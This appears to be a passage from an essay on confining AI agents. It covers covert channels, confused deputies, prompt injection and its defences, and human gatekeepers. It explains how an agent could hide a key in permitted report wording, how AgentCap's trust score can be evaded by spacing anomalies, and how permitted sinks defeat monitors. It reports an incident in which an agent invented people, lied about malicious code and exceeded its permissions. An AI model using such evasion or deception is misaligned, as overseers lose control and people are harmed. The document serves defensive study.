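Even capability systems have to represent rights as strings of data when they span more than one machine. The full version of Miller's language E uses a cryptographic protocol to connect computers that do not trust each other, and Miller and Shapiro say that its properties are somewhat weaker than those possible within one machine. A network can carry only data, so a right sent across it presumably depends on someone keeping a secret.

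### Leaking a key and guessing it

A typical secret key has 128 random bits. Someone who tries keys one by one will on average need half of the possible keys, which is 2¹²⁷. At 10¹² tries a second, that takes

2¹²⁷ / 10¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ seconds ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ years

Trying keys would still take 5 × 10¹² years with a million times more computing power. There might be a faster method, since nobody has proved that there isn't one.

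Leaking the same key over a channel of 0.01 bits a second takes 128/0.01 = 12,800 seconds, or about 3.6 hours. That channel is 10,000 times slower than the rate the Orange Book called high. Faster channels need hardly any time:

| Channel | Bits a second | Time to leak 128 bits |
|---|---|---|
| A very slow channel | 0.01 | 3.6 hours |
| Millen's example of a slow leak | 1 | 2.1 minutes |
| The Orange Book's high rate | 100 | 1.3 seconds |
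| Ge and colleagues' channel through a shared kernel | 395 | 0.3 seconds |
| Branch Target Reuse | 45,600 | 3 milliseconds |

An attacker can also combine leaking with guessing, because each leaked bit halves the number of guesses that remain. At 0.01 bits a second, the first 80 bits take 2.2 hours to leak. The receiver can then guess the other 48 in a little over two minutes on average. This works only if the receiver can test guesses at that speed, as with a file encrypted with the key, but not with a website that locks an account after ten wrong tokens.

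A longer key helps much less against leaks than against guessing. Lengthening a key from 128 to 256 bits multiplies the number of possible keys by 2¹²⁸ but only doubles the time to leak one, to about seven hours.

Frequent key replacement works better when the channel is slow. If the channel leaks r bits a second and an n-bit key expires after T seconds, n − rT bits are still unknown when it expires. A 128-bit key that lasts an hour leaks 36 bits at 0.01 bits a second, and guessing the other 92 would take about 80 million years. At one bit a second, the whole key leaks in about two minutes, and the receiver has about 58 minutes to use it before an hourly replacement.

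### Agents that hold tokens as text

An AI agent may hold an access token for an email account or a code repository as text, either in a file or in its language model's input. The agent is then using the password design, even if the sandbox around it uses object capabilities. The sandbox controls which connections the agent can open, but not what a person or program elsewhere can do with a copy of the token.

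The messages agents write may be a bigger problem for the owner than timing channels. Wherever two wordings would serve equally well, the agent's choice between them can carry one bit. A report with 128 such places can carry a whole 128-bit key, and a reader who doesn't know the code sees only a normal report. Time protection doesn't prevent this, because the report is a permitted output. For the same reason, Ge and colleagues consider covert channels impossible to prevent in a public cloud, where virtual machines are allowed to communicate with the outside world.

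On the capability view, the remedy is to keep the token outside the sandbox, in something like Karp's proxy. The agent can still leak facts and misuse the email account while it runs, and a side channel might still reach the proxy. But the agent has no key of its own to leak, and the owner can end its access by closing one connection.

### When a single fact is enough

Even a leak of facts can do great harm at a very low rate. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) accepts the usual limits on how many bits can leak but denies that they limit the damage.

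He returns to Lampson's service, which sees a customer's data and sends its owner a bill. Suppose the customer cannot write the bill herself and can only check that it looks plausible. She is then guaranteed only that the leak cannot exceed the channel's capacity times the number of messages. Now suppose the service and its owner are strategic, meaning each reasons about what the other will do. Both know a lot about the world, so both may recognize that one fact matters more than the rest, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. They need not agree on a code in advance, because each expects the other to pick the same fact. The channel then has to carry only a yes or no, which takes 100 seconds at 0.01 bits a second.

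A limit on leaks therefore supports a conclusion about harm, he says, only if somebody also establishes at least one of three things:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the fact was beforehand.

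The last condition is easy to meet if harm requires thousands of bits, such as a complete design, but hard to meet if a yes-or-no fact is enough. A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of 1 bit. One that is true of 1% of people, such as a rare diagnosis, has an entropy of only 0.08 bits.

Even then, the condition does not remove the harm. A noisy channel that can carry only half a bit in total still lets a receiver answer a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers correctly 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Schroeder de Witt says elsewhere in the note that the channel must carry almost no information about the fact, which is the safer condition.

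Schroeder de Witt's contrast between ordinary programs and strategic ones is less convincing. He says that a program somebody has specified has no reason to prefer a credit score to a random fragment of the record. But the owner of the service in Lampson's example could have written it to leak exactly the credit score, and Lampson wanted to confine arbitrary programs, including that one. So the number of bits leaked already failed to measure the harm in 1973, and Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that later work on information flow weighs leaks by their value to an adversary. A learned agent, however, can choose which fact to leak after it has seen the data, without instructions, and a more intelligent agent would choose better. The evidence that language models can coordinate in this way is still early, and he notes that their success seems to depend on shared materials and repeated contact.

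He also argues that nobody can remove every covert channel from a system of capable learned agents, partly because nobody can certify how such an agent will behave. The argument is persuasive for channels hidden in permitted messages, but it doesn't apply to the machine's own channels, because the seL4 proofs and time protection don't rely on any analysis of the confined program.

The argument also requires that the receiver can act on the leaked fact, or that the receiver's knowing it is harm enough. Suppose that one of 1,024 bank accounts contains $1 million, the rest are empty, and an accomplice can empty only one. Choosing at random, the accomplice gets $977 on average. Ten leaked bits identify the right account and raise this to $1 million, so even a limit of ten bits would not protect the money.

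Now suppose the bank lets the accomplice withdraw at most $100. The accomplice then cannot steal more than $100, however many bits leak. If the accomplice could already empty every account, the leak would make no difference, because the accomplice would get the million without it. Leaked bits help a receiver choose among the actions it can already take, so an owner who cannot close the channel can still limit the damage by limiting the receiver's authority. This fails when the leaked string is itself a key, since the key adds to what the receiver can do. It also fails when disclosure is the harm, as with a medical diagnosis, or when the owner does not control the receiver's authority.

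## Programs that misuse their authority on another's request

Limiting what a program can do directly achieves little if the program can get a more powerful one to act for it. Hardy thought capabilities were neat but unnecessary until a case of this kind at his own company changed his mind. Language models have brought the problem back in a form that capabilities only partly address.

### How a compiler overwrote the billing records

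Hardy wrote his account in 1988, about eleven years after the events. His company, Tymshare, sold time on its computers.

1. The operators installed a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. They later wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write them to STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler the right to write any file in SYSX.
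3. SYSX also held BILL, the file of billing records.
4. A user came to know that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler could write to that directory and agreed. Debugging output replaced the billing records.

An access list on BILL would also have allowed this, because the compiler was entitled to write there. The system does not check who chose the name or which of its two jobs the compiler is doing. A tighter list that let the compiler write only STAT would have protected the billing records, but the user could then have named STAT and destroyed the statistics. Hardy warns anyone trying to manage without capabilities to remember this second file.

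Checking names inside the compiler doesn't work well either. People had good reasons to send output to other directories, SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler, and BILL was not the only sensitive file in SYSX. The code had been correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra right.

Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program state whether it was using its own authority or its user's. This would have stopped the overwrite, because a request to open BILL on the user's authority would have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. When Hardy last counted, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

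With capabilities, the operators give the compiler a capability to STAT when they install it, and the user supplies a capability to the output file. The compiler uses the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user who has no capability to BILL can't pass one to the compiler, just as a user of `cat` must have the file opened first. This holds however ingenious the user is, because the compiler's code fixes in advance which capability it uses for each output.

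### The AI as requester and the AI as deputy

Hardy's case depended on three conditions:

- The deputy held authority that the requester lacked.
- The requester could choose the target by name, without having any right to it.
- The deputy could not tell the system which of its authorities a request should draw on.

A confined AI can be the requester. A coding agent in a sandbox may be unable to open files or start programs, so it asks a service outside to do so. This arrangement always meets the first condition, but meets the others only if the service accepts names and checks them against its own rights. If the service accepts only capabilities, and its code fixes how it uses each one, Hardy's remedy is complete.

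Many services do accept names. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many of the attacks disclosed against coding agents in 2025 and 2026 to the same flaw, where a check approves a name and a later step connects that name to a different object. In some cases the deputy was an ordinary developer's tool outside the sandbox, which acted on a file the agent had left for it.

Commey's system, ZTAC, makes the agent send every request to a broker. The broker works out which object the name refers to, decides whether to allow the request for that object, and checks when it acts that it has reached the same object. This is not quite Hardy's remedy, because the agent still supplies names, but it is meant to solve the same problem. Commey still found eight flaws while building and testing ZTAC, and seven were further confusions of names with objects.

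Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a different rule for requests that pass along a chain. The last program in the chain may use only authority that everyone in the chain holds:

effective authority = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Under this rule, a confined agent gains no authority by asking a more powerful service to act for it. The rule would have protected the billing records, since the user could not write BILL. But if the compiler had applied it to everything it did for the user, it could not have recorded its statistics, because the user could not write STAT. Many deputies are useful because they can do things their requesters can't, and intersecting their authority with the requester's removes that ability. Tallam argues informally for the architecture's guarantees and does not claim to have proved them.

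In the second modern form, the AI is the deputy. Suppose an assistant can read its owner's email and pay from her bank account, and a stranger sends a message with instructions to pay an invoice. If the assistant treats the message as an instruction, the attack is a prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of security risks, considers prompt injection the most significant risk for applications of this kind.

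Prompt injection meets all three of Hardy's conditions and is worse than his case in two respects. Tymshare's user was entitled to run the compiler, but the stranger has no right to instruct the assistant. The stranger can also change the task itself, for example by turning a request for a summary into a payment, whereas Tymshare's user could change only where the compiler wrote its output.

Giving the assistant capabilities instead of ambient authority doesn't solve this. Suppose it holds only three capabilities, one to read the mailbox, one to send messages and one to make payments. After reading the stranger's email, it chooses to use the payment capability. The system allows the payment because the assistant holds that capability and named it explicitly. In Hardy's compiler, a programmer had fixed which capability went with which job, whereas a language model chooses by interpreting everything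 it has read, including the stranger's text.

The owner can withhold the payment capability when she wants only a summary. But if she asks the assistant to pay the bills in her inbox, it needs access to both her mailbox and her money. Commey notes that training or filtering a model against injected instructions reduces how often attacks succeed, but attackers who adapt to these defences still get through. Several designers have therefore tried to fix the choice outside the model, as the programmer did for the compiler.

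### Separating the plan from the data

Google DeepMind presented CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", in 2025. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes all the calls to tools.
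3. If the plan needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and only returns a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

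CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, but they are tags on data and not references that give a right to use something.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a channel's messages and send him "Meeting at 3pm". The plan has three steps: read the messages, extract the address, and send the text. An attacker who posts in the channel may get the quarantined model to return the wrong address, but can't add a fourth step. If the plan branches on the messages' contents, the attacker may also influence which branch runs, but can't add or change branches.

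The policy determines whether the text goes to the wrong address. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources blocks the attack, but it also blocks the honest request, because Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted channel. The owner then has to accept the risk, provide the address herself or approve the call.

CaMeL's policies consider one call at a time, when the plan reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their program turns the plan into a diagram of every path it could take, then tests rules such as this one against the diagram:

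**AG**(send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**AG** means "at every point on every path", so the rule requires that whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted text. Other rules can require every path to close any ticket it opens. Schneider's monitor could not enforce such a rule, but this check can reject a plan that breaks it. If a plan fails, the privileged model gets a description of the path that broke the rule and tries again. The check may reject some safe plans because the diagram allows loops to run any number of times.

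CaMeL's protection reduces the share of ordinary tasks completed and requires more computation. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's results before seeing them, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, got reasonable results only after adding descriptions of every tool's output format. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 50.4% without a defence, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.2% to 28.1%. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output as with no defence. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight filters because the programs it writes are longer than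 ordinary tool requests.

### Checking capabilities before the code runs

CaMeL requires one model to avoid untrusted text and write an honest plan. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement. They assume that the model running the agent may be a fully cooperating attacker, and they check the code it writes.

Their system, TACIT, makes the agent write in a restricted form of the programming language Scala 3. Capabilities here are object capabilities in Miller's sense, with one addition: the type of each value records which capabilities the value can reach. A function that takes text and uses file `f` has the type

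`String ->{f} Unit`

while a function that takes text, returns text and can reach no capability has the type

`String -> String`

The compiler can therefore tell before the code runs whether a function could affect anything outside itself.

TACIT puts secret text in a wrapper that accepts only functions of the second kind and wraps their results again. The agent can write code that counts the words in a secret file, but not code that sends the words anywhere. If the agent prints the result, it gets asterisks, while the user sees the real text on her screen. For tasks that need language skills, such as summarizing, the code can pass the secret to a separate trusted model, whose answer also stays wrapped.

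Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a directory of secrets. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with 10 injected instructions, and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed a secret in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With it, neither model revealed any. This is the pattern to expect if protection doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour, though two models are a small sample.

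The restrictions did little harm to ordinary work. On simulated customer service, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls, perhaps because the compiler's error messages helped them. At most 7.9% of the pieces of code in these tests needed another attempt. On a set of real software problems, the one model tested solved 41.7% with the restrictions and 43.3% without them.

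Machine-checked proofs exist for the core type system, and *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) gives one for an extension of it. Odersky and colleagues say that a further proof is needed to show that their restricted language has all the properties claimed for it. Their guarantee also does not cover timing channels or what an outside command does once the agent has started it.

The types protect secrets better than they prevent misuse. In the customer-service test, the airline's tool for cancelling a reservation takes the reservation's number as text, so the compiler accepts a misled agent's code even if it cancels the wrong reservation. Odersky and colleagues maintain that a harmful injection must either move private data somewhere forbidden or use a capability that the agent was not given, but cancelling the wrong reservation does neither. Hardy's remedy would help. If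 the tool took a capability to one reservation instead of a number, the agent could cancel only reservations whose capabilities it had received.

### What common frameworks check

Most agents have neither of these protections. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public source code of three popular agent toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. The paper examines whether anything checks the actual values in a tool call, such as the amount and the account, after the model proposes the call and before it takes effect.

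All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none refuses a call when the agent passes a tool unauthorized values. A developer can add a check for this or require human approval, but one who relies on the defaults has built a confused deputy. The "capability gates" of the title are lists of available tools, so an agent with access to the refund tool could refund anyone.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic set up a pretend merchant account and a fixed model output with a call to redirect the merchant's money to a new account. LangChain made the change, but a control called ScopeGate refused the same call because the new account was not on the operator's list. In separate simulated tests of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. These figures count attempts rather than thefts,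 and the source gives no margin of error for the comparison.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks. An attacking model then had 40 rounds to learn from ScopeGate's refusals. It made 29 unauthorized requests, and ScopeGate refused them all. This is moderate evidence because the same person designed the control and the attacks, and the study covers only the toolkits' public code. ScopeGate's limits are also no tighter than the operator's rules. If the rules allow refunds of up to $100 but don't limit how many, a misled agent can give away $100 repeatedly.

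### Rights for a single call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires the agent to obtain a new right for each call. The agent proposes an action and states its purpose. A program outside the model checks the proposal against a policy and issues a signed token if the proposal passes. In the paper's banking example, the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

The policy also specifies which values need support from a trusted source. An agent that reads an attacker's account number in a transaction record can't pay that account unless the number also appears somewhere trusted, such as the user's request. This takes part of the deputy's choice away from the model, which can still decide to make a payment but can't choose the recipient from untrusted text alone.

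On AgentDojo, the system reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had fixed their policies before the tests, so the difference between 5.1% and zero presumably comes from the models. The policy alone can't explain the zero, because some attacks got past it with GPT-4o. Some of those attacks were meant only to make the model write a certain text, which a check on tools can't prevent. Others used values that the policy had not marked as sensitive, or that arrived through a field nobody had labelled as untrusted.

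### Where a permitted outlet is enough

Agents also pass work to other agents, and with it authority. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, attach to each agent a grant that lists its purpose, the kinds of data it may carry, the operations it may perform and the sinks it may send data to. A sink is any destination, such as an email address or a shared note. An agent can give another agent only an equal or smaller grant, so along any chain of grants G₀, G₁, …, Gₖ,

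sinks(Gₖ) ⊆ … ⊆ sinks(G₁) ⊆ sinks(G₀)

The last agent can't reach a sink that the user left out of the first grant, however many agents lie between it and the user. If the user cancels the task, the first grant and every grant derived from it stop working.

Tran-Truong and colleagues then prove that a monitor like this can't prevent every leak. Its decision depends on the agent, its purpose, the operation, the data labels, the sink and the chain of grants, but not on the content of the message. If it allows a harmless message to a sink that outsiders can read, it must also allow a message that contains a secret when everything else about the request is the same, and the outsiders can then read the secret.

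Nothing else changes if the agent labels its own data, as in their prototype, or if the task requires it to handle that secret. If a trusted program attached accurate labels, as CaMeL's interpreter tries to do, the monitor could refuse to send a kind of data that the task didn't need. The proof is therefore most troubling for agents that must work with a secret and write to a public place in the same task.

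Their tests include such an agent, which reviews code with an undisclosed flaw and posts comments that outsiders can see. Across 45 attacked runs of five kinds of office work, leaks fell from 38 without protection to 9 with it. All nine came from the nine code-review runs, so the monitor failed whenever the permitted sink was public, and only then. The overall leak rate of 20% therefore depends more on how many runs had a public sink than on how well the monitor works.

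In a related test, a filter that checked every message for the secret stopped all the leaks but also blocked four of five legitimate messages. An agent could presumably get past such a filter by rewording or encoding the secret, but rewording doesn't add to the destinations a grant allows.

The designs faced different attacks, so the rows of the table are not a ranking.

| Design | Test | Successful attacks | Ordinary work completed | Cost |
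|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% (50.4% without it) | 28.1% of tasks (63.2% without it) | 2.7 to 2.8 times as much text, measured with GPT-4o |
| TACIT | 131 trials with each of two models | None (2 and 11 without the wrapper) | 99.2% and 90.0% of tasks | Up to 7.9% of code needs another attempt |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 | 5.1% and 0% (45.6% and 33.2% without it) | 3.1 and 7.2 points fewer tasks than without it | Under 0.2 milliseconds per check |
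| DelegateGuard | 45 attacked and 45 ordinary runs | 9 (38 without it) | All 45 runs | 1 to 2 microseconds per check |
| ZTAC | 74 attacks by a fully controlled agent | 2, with 14 more held for review (56 with a list of allowed tools and a typical sandbox) | 43 of 46 operations, but 4 of 7 workflows | 4 milliseconds per request |

Both attacks that beat ZTAC also used a sink that the agent was allowed to reach, hiding a secret in traffic to that address.

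### Which limits hold for any model

A limit holds for every model if ordinary software applies it to something definite, such as an account number, a sink or a function's type. No email can add an account to ScopeGate's list, and an agent under DelegateGuard can pass on access to a sink only if it has that access itself. These guarantees assume that the checking software is correct and that every action goes through it. Mellafe Zuvic adds that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, since a misled model could then authorize its own requests.

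CaMeL's guarantee about plans holds against any attacker who writes the untrusted text and any quarantined model, because neither can add a step to the plan. It does not hold for every privileged model, because one with aims of its own could write a harmful plan, and only the policies would then limit the damage. TACIT protects secrets even from a hostile agent, apart from the cases it excludes, as long as the compiler and the library have no exploitable flaw.

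AgentCap includes two checks that a more intelligent model could defeat. The first is the stated purpose, which the model supplies itself, so a dishonest model would give one that the policy accepts. The second is a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refusal or other anomaly. The system isolates an agent whose score drops below 0.3, and three anomalies in a row are enough for that. However, each normal action closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so 79 normal actions after one anomaly bring the score back to 0.8, and an agent that spaced out its attempts would never reach the limit.

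A more capable agent may also write new tools for itself. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, applies the object-capability rule to this case, so new tools change what an agent can request but give it no new authority over things that already exist. The paper's main test recorded no unauthorized effects in 119 checks. The rule doesn't depend on how good the tools are, but Zhang's system assumes that the host operating system, the Python interpreter and the people who approve requests can be trusted.

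None of these systems guarantees that a model will use a permitted action only when its owner would want it to. They limit the harm, and how well they do so depends on whoever writes the grants. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added a single external sink for convenience, 30 of 45 previously unsuccessful attacks succeeded, even though the monitor enforced its rules exactly as written.

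## People who act on an AI's requests

Software can block payments to unlisted accounts, but a person still writes the list, approves the requests that the software holds back, and reads the agent's reports. That person is a deputy in the same formal sense as Hardy's compiler, because they have authority that the agent lacks and use it at the agent's request.

Hardy's three conditions fit a person even better than they fit the compiler. Suppose Cassie reads the output of a confined program and can do many things that the program can't. The program can mention any of these things to her, since it needs no capability to write the words "payroll account". Nothing keeps her authorities apart, because she can copy an answer into a spreadsheet and also type a password into a website. Hardy's remedy was to let the compiler's code fix which capability served which job, but Cassie decides what to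 do by thinking about what she has read.

An arrangement-only bound therefore has to include everything she might decide to do. If a program P can send text to readers r₁ to rₖ, and act(x) means everything that x could bring about by any choice open to x, then

bound(P) = act(P) ∪ act(r₁) ∪ … ∪ act(rₖ)

P's capabilities determine only the first term of the bound. Even if a designer reduces that term to sending text, the bound still includes whatever the people who read the text can do with their telephones, car keys and bank cards, and no C-list includes those actions.

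Capability designers who write about AI concede that "phishing can be used to get ocaps [object capabilities] as well as passwords", meaning that fraudulent messages can trick people into handing over either. They add that a trickster can get people to misuse permissions they hold legitimately. Any tighter limit on what a confined AI can do through people depends on how they respond to its requests. The evidence on that ranges from private games to experiments with thousands of participants.

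### Games with a pretend AI

The games are the weakest evidence. Yudkowsky devised them in 2002 for people who thought they could keep an AI in a box by always saying no. One player pretends to be the AI and the other is the gatekeeper, and they type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small sum, which was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. After those two games he wrote down a fuller set of rules:

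- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist in any way, including a flat refusal to be convinced.
- The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game.
- Only a voluntary release counts. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not, and neither does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to get loose.
- The AI player decides how every test in the story turns out. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer can get one, and it works.
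- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome unless both agree.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing the AI, persuaded both gatekeepers in 2002 to let him out. He later played three games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports two wins and provides a new version of the rules, having found the original lacking. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a defeat from the gatekeeper's side. The player behind *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* spent a lot of time designing nanobots, which the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers approved. This would more or less have freed a real AI, but it didn't count under the rules.

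Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". One honest win against a gatekeeper determined to refuse is enough to refute the claim that no such gatekeeper can be persuaded. His policy in 2002 was to play only against people who said they couldn't imagine losing, though by his later account the gatekeepers in the three higher-stakes games seemed curious rather than convinced they couldn't lose. The wins don't establish a success rate, because nobody has a list of all the games and people are more likely to post about a surprising win than an uneventful loss.

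A sceptic who read the winning argument would probably decide that it would never have worked on them, which is why it is secret. The secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the argument would work on a gatekeeper in charge of a real AI. The two gatekeepers of 2002 released the AI by typing a few words and gave up only a small payment. Those in his three later games had thousands of dollars at stake, but they couldn't release anything dangerous either. However, a human played the AI and had only one evening. The low stakes made release more likely than it would be with a real AI, and the human player's limits made it less likely, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

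### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to manipulate real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking skills in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions.

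The worst case involved a public open-source project, which the agent seems to have mistakenly connected with its task. It tried to get malicious code into the project, which required a maintainer's approval. So it proposed the change, researched the maintainers and invented people to vouch for the code. When someone warned publicly that the change was malicious, the agent denied it and posted a favourable review under one of the invented names, timed to look independent. The maintainer refused the code. The timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces from the technical report covers 34.5 hours.

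The agent stayed in its sandbox, but it had permission to use the internet and so could ask maintainers to do things it could not do itself. AISI found no resulting harm and is cautious about what the case means. The instructions for some runs wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, and it is still unclear how far the agent believed the maintainers were real.

The maintainer here did not become a confused deputy. That is encouraging, but it is one case, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". According to Willison, a suspicious outsider also ran the code in an isolated environment to see what it did, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The isolation limited what the agent could reach, even though the outsider's suspicion had not kept it out.

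### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

Far better evidence exists on how persuasive current models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

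The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
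|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Conversations with canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

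The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Someone who keeps an AI in a box could remove the lead that current models have by limiting it to short, slow answers, but it would still be as persuasive as a championship debater.

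The experiments measured opinions and small donations, though. Moving 13 points on a policy question is very different from breaking a rule one has promised to keep, and nobody had asked these participants to resist. The effects also faded. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading offers little protection when the person persuaded is a gatekeeper, because letting the program out takes only a moment.

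### How often people approve

Agents usually don't need to give an argument to get a request approved. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked before running a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

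Anthropic calls this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company had a reason to emphasize the problem, since it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so real users may do better. But these caveats don't easily explain the decline within a session, which matters to anyone planning to have people watch an AI for months.

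The automatic check is not a firmer boundary than a person. When Apollo Research, an outside company, attacked it, the check missed 12% of the attacks, and 7% after Anthropic had improved it. Unlike a human deputy, the check doesn't tire, but nobody has established how either would respond to every possible command.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a separate experiment with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. A model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group, of 35 people, wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

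The people who wrote rules in advance did worst. They let through 148 of 245 unrequested actions (60%), about 20 percentage points more than the people who judged every action. Most of their rules, 114 of 140, were set to "ask", so they still had to make decisions during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 actions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 reports of damage to real files. How users reviewed the agents' actions contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A user who approves a routine-looking request to run a short script authorizes everything in the script.

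Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that they check an agent's actions more carefully when an action is risky or the task matters, and less carefully under time pressure or when they trust the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them have evidently stopped reading requests and watch the work instead, which helps only if they can undo a mistake.

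### A gatekeeper nobody has tested

A laboratory that confined a superintelligence would presumably choose its readers carefully, train them to expect manipulation and keep them in the job for months. Nobody in these studies was in that position. The game players expected manipulation, but from another human and for only a couple of hours. The participants in the persuasion trials had no reason to be on guard. In the approval experiments nobody tried to persuade anyone, so the low refusal rates measure inattention. The maintainer came closest, but faced a persistent agent for at most a day and a half. All the AI systems involved date from 2026 or shortly before, while the critics' argument is about a far more capable system.

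Training could make a large difference to how often gatekeepers give in. Months of contact could help the gatekeepers, who might learn the program's habits, or the program, which might learn theirs. Somebody could test this for current models by training gatekeepers, paying them well to hold out for several months, and publishing the transcripts. The resulting rate would apply only to those models and gatekeepers. It could not support a guarantee that holds however intelligent the program is, because the test would cover only the messages those models happened to write.

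### When the choice is the grant

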